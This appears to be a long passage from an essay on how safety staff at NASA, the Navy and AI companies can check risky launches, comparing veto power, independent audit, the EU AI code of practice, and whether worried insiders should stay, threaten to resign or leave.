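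NASA had already received much of this advice. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission told it to create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety organisation one of three "keys" needed for a launch. That December, about six weeks before the Columbia disaster, NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) described how the Navy kept waivers to a minimum and checked compliance independently of programme managers.

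The power to veto a launch would probably not have saved Columbia on its own. The foam hit the wing after launch, and people who stay silent as advisers may also stay silent when they have a veto. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore wanted to change who paid the safety staff as well as what they could do. It recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

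### NASA's technical authority since Columbia

NASA accepted the idea but spread the authority across the agency. In December 2003 its inspector general wrote that the decentralised plan was inconsistent with the Board's report (quoted in Cowing, 2003). NASA eventually gave technical authority to engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them at its space centres, who could take a disagreement up to the head of the agency.

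The new system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, formally recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Although he overruled them, their objection was on record, the public knew about it, and he had to explain his decision. The safety staff had done much less during Columbia's last flight.

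The results were worse in June 2024, when several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA's desire for a second company able to fly its crews at times overrode technical concerns, according to an investigation described by Aerospace America. The investigators called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant" (Michigan Public, 2026), and one person they interviewed compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill" (Roberto, 2026). Discussions improved later in the mission, after key personnel changed at Boeing, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. The people who doubted Starliner had lost some important arguments before launch, but they won the one over whether the astronauts should return in it.

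In February 2026 NASA's outside safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, according to a NASA news release. The panel wants this authority to have adequate resources and guaranteed independence from cost and schedule pressure, as summarised in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The Columbia investigators asked for much the same 23 years earlier. Budget cuts may make this harder, since NASA's staff is set to shrink to its smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

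### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to isolating the effect of independence than a comparison of the Navy and NASA, which differ in too many other ways. Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for two years of new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

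Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation between plants), with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

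Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were more honest under the new ones. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the new rules changed several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Honest reports also mattered to the plants, because the regulator could penalise them or shut them down.

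These auditors were outsiders, which limits what we can learn from them about insiders. An employee depends on her company for her salary and career, so who pays her may affect her even more than it affected the auditors. But she also knows where to look for problems and can raise them while the product is still being built. An outsider can show that a company's safety report is wrong, but usually can't show who inside knew or whether their objections changed anything. Pollution is also easier to check than a judgement that an AI model's remaining risk is acceptable. A second team can rerun a test of the model's hacking skills, but it can't measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

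Outsiders also need access to the version of the product that will actually be used. The Air Force relies on the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, to verify independently that its rockets are ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those rockets, against 14.6% for commercial ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Yet in 1999 an Air Force rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because its software contained one wrong number. Engineers at the launch site had noticed odd readings a week earlier, but they raised them by voicemail and email, and colleagues explained them away. An independent contractor had tested the software, but with default values instead of the ones loaded for the flight, according to *Engineering a Safer World*. An AI evaluator could similarly miss a danger by testing an earlier version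 of a model than the one the company releases.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks of their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, a company should go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

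The code also divides up responsibility for risk. Some executives manage the risks, and a board or similar independent body oversees that work. A different executive, who must not run research or product development, monitors how well the company is managing the risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole system works. Companies must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

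This is quite close to the Navy's separation of powers, but the companies' published arrangements don't clearly match it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, and OpenAI's head of safety systems reports to an executive who also runs research. Either company may have given the monitoring job to someone else. The public version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name anyone for that job, although it assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. Those directors would need the power to stop a release by the parent company, and the document doesn't explain how they could do so.

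The table compares the code with the companies' own published arrangements on six features that seem to have mattered in these cases.

| Feature | EU code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on those who want to proceed | Company must judge risks acceptable first | Written justification; assumes a threshold is crossed if it can't rule this out | Risk Reports argue the case; no general promise to pause | Models at listed thresholds need a finding that risk is acceptable |
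| Separate reporting line | Monitoring executive may not run research or products | Management appoints the advisory group; board committee sits above it | Officer is also chief science officer | Launch forum; no separate safety officer named |
| Protected tenure and budget | Adequate resources; no fixed tenure | One-year terms for advisers; no protected budget | None published for the officer | None published |
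| Access to information | Adequate access; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Advisers get test results; board committee can demand reports | Trustees can request outside review | Not specified |
| Disclosure when the insider is overruled | Company must explain why it accepted the risk, but need not report objections | No published duty | No general duty; board and trustees must approve some decisions | No published duty |
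| Outside body able to act | European Commission can fine companies and order models off the market | Nonprofit's committee can halt a release | Trustees can elect directors but not halt a release | Alphabet's council only advises |

The evidence for these features is uneven. The burden of proof and control over money were important in both SUBSAFE's success and NASA's failure. The best example for tenure is Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, whose director serves at least eight years. By 2003 its reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Good training and design probably contributed more to that record than the director's long term did. But President Trump's dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 shows how little an official can rely on her powers without secure tenure. The case for disclosing overruled objections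 rests mostly on examples like Discovery's launch in 2006.

OpenAI's board committee has the strongest formal power to stop a release, but the people who advise on each model have little protection from management. Google may have better protections than it has published, but outsiders have little reason to assume so.

Companies have also accepted the burden of proof only in part. OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail. It also treats capability test results as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough. The Navy can inspect every weld, but no test can yet prove that a capable model will never behave dangerously. A company that demanded the Navy's standard of proof might never release a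 model, so someone has to choose a lower standard. An insider has more power if the company sets that standard before it knows which model will fail to meet it.

### Should AI companies have internal auditors?

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a partial remedy in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Large companies commonly divide risk management into three lines. Product managers handle the risks of their own work, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs well. The auditors report to the board rather than to the chief executive.

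An internal auditor might rerun some safety tests, check that promised safeguards are switched on, or compare what a safety group heard with what the testers knew, but she would not approve or reject releases. Schuett argues that internal audits would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Telling directors about problems would then be someone's job, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's board had to learn about problems at the company from Ilya Sutskever.

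The repeat measurements in Gujarat suggest how an auditor could work. Suppose a team has shaded the results of 20 tests to make a model look safer. If the auditor repeats a random tenth of all tests and recognises any shaded results among them, she has about an 88% chance of catching at least one. The team would know this in advance, which might deter it from shading results.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that management can capture the auditors, and that auditors may lack the expertise to notice bad practices. The lack of expertise could be a serious problem in AI, where the best people to judge a test are often the ones who designed it. An auditor also depends on the board to act on her findings, and OpenAI's board tried to act in 2023 and failed.

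### The case against strong vetoes

A veto can lead people to work around the person who holds it. They may apply for an exemption, as happened with the Scorpion, or call a release an experiment to avoid the usual rules. Management may also give the veto to someone who will rarely use it.

A veto can lose its benefit if the chief executive chooses who holds it. In an invented example, a strict officer would object to 60 of 100 dangerous releases and a compliant one to 15. If the strict officer can only advise and wins 40% of her arguments, she stops 24 releases. With a veto she would stop all 60, which gives the chief executive a much stronger reason to appoint the compliant officer instead. The compliant officer would stop only 15 with the veto, fewer than the strict officer would stop by advising.

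This is a good argument against letting a chief executive choose who holds the veto. The argument is weaker if independent directors appoint the veto holder for a fixed term and only they can remove her. The chief executive would then no longer choose the person who checks him, though directors can choose badly too, especially if they share his priorities.

Evasion is harder to prevent, but SUBSAFE and the Columbia investigators suggest some ways to limit it. The Navy's strict SUBSAFE rules cover only the risk of losing a submarine to flooding. A company could similarly confine a veto to catastrophic risks, so that it wouldn't affect most product teams. The investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, because that decision determines which problems get reviewed. At an AI company, the holder of the veto would need to be the one who decides whether something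 is a release or an experiment.

A company could also let its board override the veto, as long as the directors sent their reasons and the officer's objection to a regulator. The officer would stop fewer releases than with an absolute veto, but management would have less reason to avoid her or want someone more compliant in the post.

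## Is it better to stay, to threaten to resign or to leave?

An insider with no veto, or one whose board has overridden her, can still resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving a declining organisation (*exit*) with staying and trying to change it (*voice*). He wrote about customers and citizens as well as employees, and argued that each option affects how well the other works.

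### How the possibility of leaving helps an objection

Managers have more reason to listen to an employee who might leave. Suppose postponing a launch would cost an AI company $10 million, and losing a safety researcher would cost it $4 million in recruitment, lost work and bad publicity. She threatens to resign, and the executives think there is a 50% chance that she means it. They launch anyway, because ignoring her has an expected cost of $2 million, which is less than the cost of postponing.

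If six such researchers make the threat together, and the executives think there is a 50% chance that all six will leave, the expected cost of ignoring them is $12 million, so the executives postpone the launch. But if the same six made this threat last year, lost the argument and stayed, the executives might put the chance at only 20%. The expected cost then falls to $4.8 million, so they go ahead with the launch.

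Hirschman used *loyalty* to mean an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave. A loyal employee keeps arguing when a less attached one would have taken another job. If she threatens to resign, colleagues who know what she would be giving up will take her seriously. But if managers conclude that she would never leave, they can let her argue and change nothing.

Leaving can also be too easy. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though their customers could send goods by lorry instead. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and losing their business put little pressure on the railway because it could fall back on public money. AI safety researchers can usually find other work quickly, and those who worry most about a company's conduct are probably among the first to leave it.

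A researcher who leaves an AI company still lives with whatever risks it creates, unlike a customer who escapes a bad product by changing brands. Hirschman thought people in the researcher's position may find it harder to leave as the organisation gets worse, because they become more convinced that only their presence prevents a disaster. He drew on James Thomson's account of the effectiveness trap among officials who doubted the Vietnam War, and was struck by how rarely they resigned in protest.

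### The surveillance programme of 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications and collect phone and internet records in bulk, all without court orders. He had to renew the authorisation about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful.

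Early in 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the Justice Department lawyer who later advised the CIA to stop waterboarding, concluded that parts of the programme had no adequate legal basis. The most important was the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as who had emailed whom. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed. In March he took over the powers of the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who was seriously ill, and refused to certify the programme.

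On 10 March, the day before the authorisation was due to expire, two of Bush's closest aides went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him to sign. Comey had hurried there first. Ashcroft refused and pointed out that Comey now had the authority. The next day Bush renewed the programme with the signature of the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, in place of the attorney general's.

Comey wrote a resignation letter. FBI director Robert Mueller, Goldsmith and several other senior officials prepared to leave too. Comey later told the Senate that Ashcroft's chief of staff had asked him to wait a few days, so that Ashcroft would be well enough to resign with them. On 12 March Bush met Comey and Mueller separately, and then told the Justice Department to make whatever changes it needed to certify the programme. Later that month he stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata.

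Bush could have replaced Comey alone without much trouble. He would have found it far harder to replace the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI at the same time, less than eight months before an election, without Congress and reporters asking why. Any honest answer would have exposed a secret programme. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he thought of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two leaders of the Justice Department resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate prosecutor.

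The officials also controlled the attorney general's signature, which Bush needed. He continued the programme without it, but Gonzales's signature was a poor substitute. Communications companies were handing over data after receiving letters saying that the attorney general had found the programme lawful. According to a later Senate report, one letter had to cite the White House counsel instead, and the companies' lawyers might well have objected if that had continued.

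The officials won without resigning or speaking publicly. But in July 2004 a secret court approved bulk collection of internet metadata under a different law, and the collection resumed after less than four months. Comey and Goldsmith had objected to the legal basis and got a new one, so for them this was a success. An official who thought the government should not collect such data at all would have gained very little.

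Safety staff at AI companies rarely have all of these advantages. OpenAI's chief executive does not need a safety adviser's signature to release a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a stronger position if the company still requires his approval, but he is also one of its founders. Employees acting together can certainly put more pressure on a company than it can withstand, as OpenAI's staff did when their letter helped to bring Sam Altman back in 2023, but there is no publicly known case of safety staff jointly threatening to resign over a release.

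### Leike, Coxon and Robinson

In the best-known departures from AI companies, employees decided individually to leave and announced it once the decision was final. By then, managers can't keep an employee by changing course, so her departure can have an effect only by persuading other people.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, left in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Eleven days after the criticism, the company announced its Safety and Security Committee.

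The criticism may have hastened that announcement, but OpenAI had other reasons to make it. It had been rebuilding its board since November, it was starting to train its next major model, and the press had just exposed its agreements with departing staff. The new committee had little power at first. Leike's departure did not get his colleagues the computing power he had said they lacked, because OpenAI dissolved the team. He joined Anthropic that month and continued his research there.

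Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic making models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

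In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity easier to believe. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would eventually force it to cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what a researcher expected Anthropic to do than of what it had done.

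Several colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In an internal chat seen by the New York Times, one employee wrote that everybody had been saying this and "the only difference now is that it's gone public" (quoted in Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026)). Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment (Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI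 development* (2026)).

Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He also changed Anthropic's policy by committing the company to give independent evaluators permanent access, on the same terms as its own risk-assessment teams. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

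The change had been coming for months, so it can't simply be credited to Coxon. Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily (The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026)). At about the same time, employees of several AI companies, Amodei among them, signed a letter asking the US government to help them pace the automation of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic soon after it appeared.

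Amodei cited the growing ability of models to build their successors and a series of safety incidents. Coxon, too, thought that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies more feasible (quoted in Mathrubhumi, 2026). Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei published his plan, and it put pressure on politicians. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

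Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Leike was far more senior and made much the same complaint, so rank doesn't explain the difference. Lichtenberg attributes it partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown sharply by 2026, and partly to popular posts attracting more attention. An insider planning to resign can't count on either factor. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a similar warning in February 2026, his post got about 1 million views in two days.

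David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing their problems "guarantees periodic failures", which were growing as its models became more powerful (Bot Mutiny). He wanted companies to copy nuclear power plants' "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, suggesting he blamed the pace of work more than the people.

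An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Much of this was already under way. OpenAI had paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before the essay came out. In November it introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough and have long been used in the nuclear industry. That is close to what Robinson wanted, but OpenAI had argued for safety cases in September, so he can't have given it the idea. He may have helped people inside the company who were already pressing for them.

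### Should safety-minded people take these jobs?

Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether "it's happening anyway" is a good reason to keep their heads down. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has made a case for staying even at a careless company. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he imagines a rushed developer that talks about AI risk but doesn't take it very seriously. Ten of its employees are really worried about losing control of its models. They have little political capital, and keep their jobs only as long as letting them work is easier than firing them.

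Shlegeris thinks these ten could still reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful, and that "ten is much better than zero". He usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on the person's skills. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where many others would do the same work. So his argument is strongest for the first few people at the least careful companies, where safety researchers would probably least like to work.

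The choice also depends on who would replace the insider. If a worried researcher resigns from a small team, the company may hire somebody who sees less danger, or nobody at all. This matters much less for a job like Coxon's. Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher to do similar work, so his departure probably slowed the company very little, and most of the departure's effect came from what he said.

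Commenters on Shlegeris's essay doubted that the ten would get the 3% of the company's computing power he had imagined them using. One estimated about 1%, their share of the workforce if the company has 1,000 researchers, then lowered this to 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other people's. He thought they could still do something useful with that. Another pointed out that 3% of a big company's computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team.

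The commenters also expected little cooperation. One argued that almost any useful change makes somebody else's work harder, and that a team without authority can't insist on it. Others suggested that the company might keep the ten away from important information, or decide that people who worry about AI cause trouble and stop hiring them. Someone defending Shlegeris in a reply conceded that some of the ten would need political skills that are unusual among safety researchers. Ten people chosen at random might therefore achieve much less than the ten he has in mind.

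Critics of taking such jobs also argue that a safety researcher can do harm by being good at her work, because her presence makes the company look responsible to regulators, customers and possible recruits, whether or not anyone follows her advice. When Coxon moved to Anthropic, he considered it more cautious than OpenAI. If Anthropic's reputation helped attract him, the people who earned it also helped the company hire someone whose job was to make models more powerful.

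Safety research can speed up development more directly. Paul Christiano and his colleagues developed training on human feedback partly as a step towards making AI do what people want, and the method later helped to turn language models into popular chatbots. Companies wanted models that followed instructions and would probably have found a similar method before long, so the research may have sped up ChatGPT's arrival by much less than its success suggests. But a researcher who joins a company to work on safety should expect the company to use her discoveries in its products.

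But some kinds of influence are available only to people who stay. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon was newsworthy because he was still responsible for alignment science at Anthropic. If he had left in 2024, his estimate of the risk would have been one of many from outsiders.

### What would settle the choice?

An insider can compare the effects of staying and leaving. Suppose her safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe this year by 5 in 100,000, but her reputation and her help with products raise it by 1 in 100,000, for a net reduction of 4. If she left, her replacement would achieve a net reduction of 2.5 and she could achieve 2 by working for an outside evaluator, for a total of 4.5, slightly more than if she stayed. But if the company would leave her post empty, leaving would achieve only 2, and she should stay.

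Nobody can estimate such figures precisely, but an applicant can find out some of what they depend on. She can ask how many people already do the work, how long similar posts have stayed empty, how much computing power the team received last year, and what happened the last time it objected to a release. She can also ask how much of her time would go into improving products or reassuring outsiders. If the company won't answer before hiring her, she should not expect much influence afterwards.

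A threat to resign makes sense in fewer cases. The company has to need something from the insider, such as a required approval or knowledge that few others have, and it helps a great deal if colleagues would leave too. The company must also be able to meet the demand. Comey and Mueller wanted changes that Bush could order within days. Coxon wanted the whole industry to change direction, which Anthropic could not have delivered however much it wanted to keep him.

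Leaving publicly is most useful when an insider knows something important that outsiders don't, and can disclose it legally. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution, and most had not directly criticised their former employers. One former OpenAI employee replied that he had left partly because he distrusted the company's leaders, and that if its safety policies had been his reason, he would have checked the facts and made specific objections internally first. Specific objections give the company a chance to fix the problem, and give the employee something definite to report if it refuses.

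An insider who threatens to resign also has to be able to afford to leave. If much of her wealth is in unvested shares that she would lose by leaving, her threat is less believable, and her managers can look up when the shares vest.
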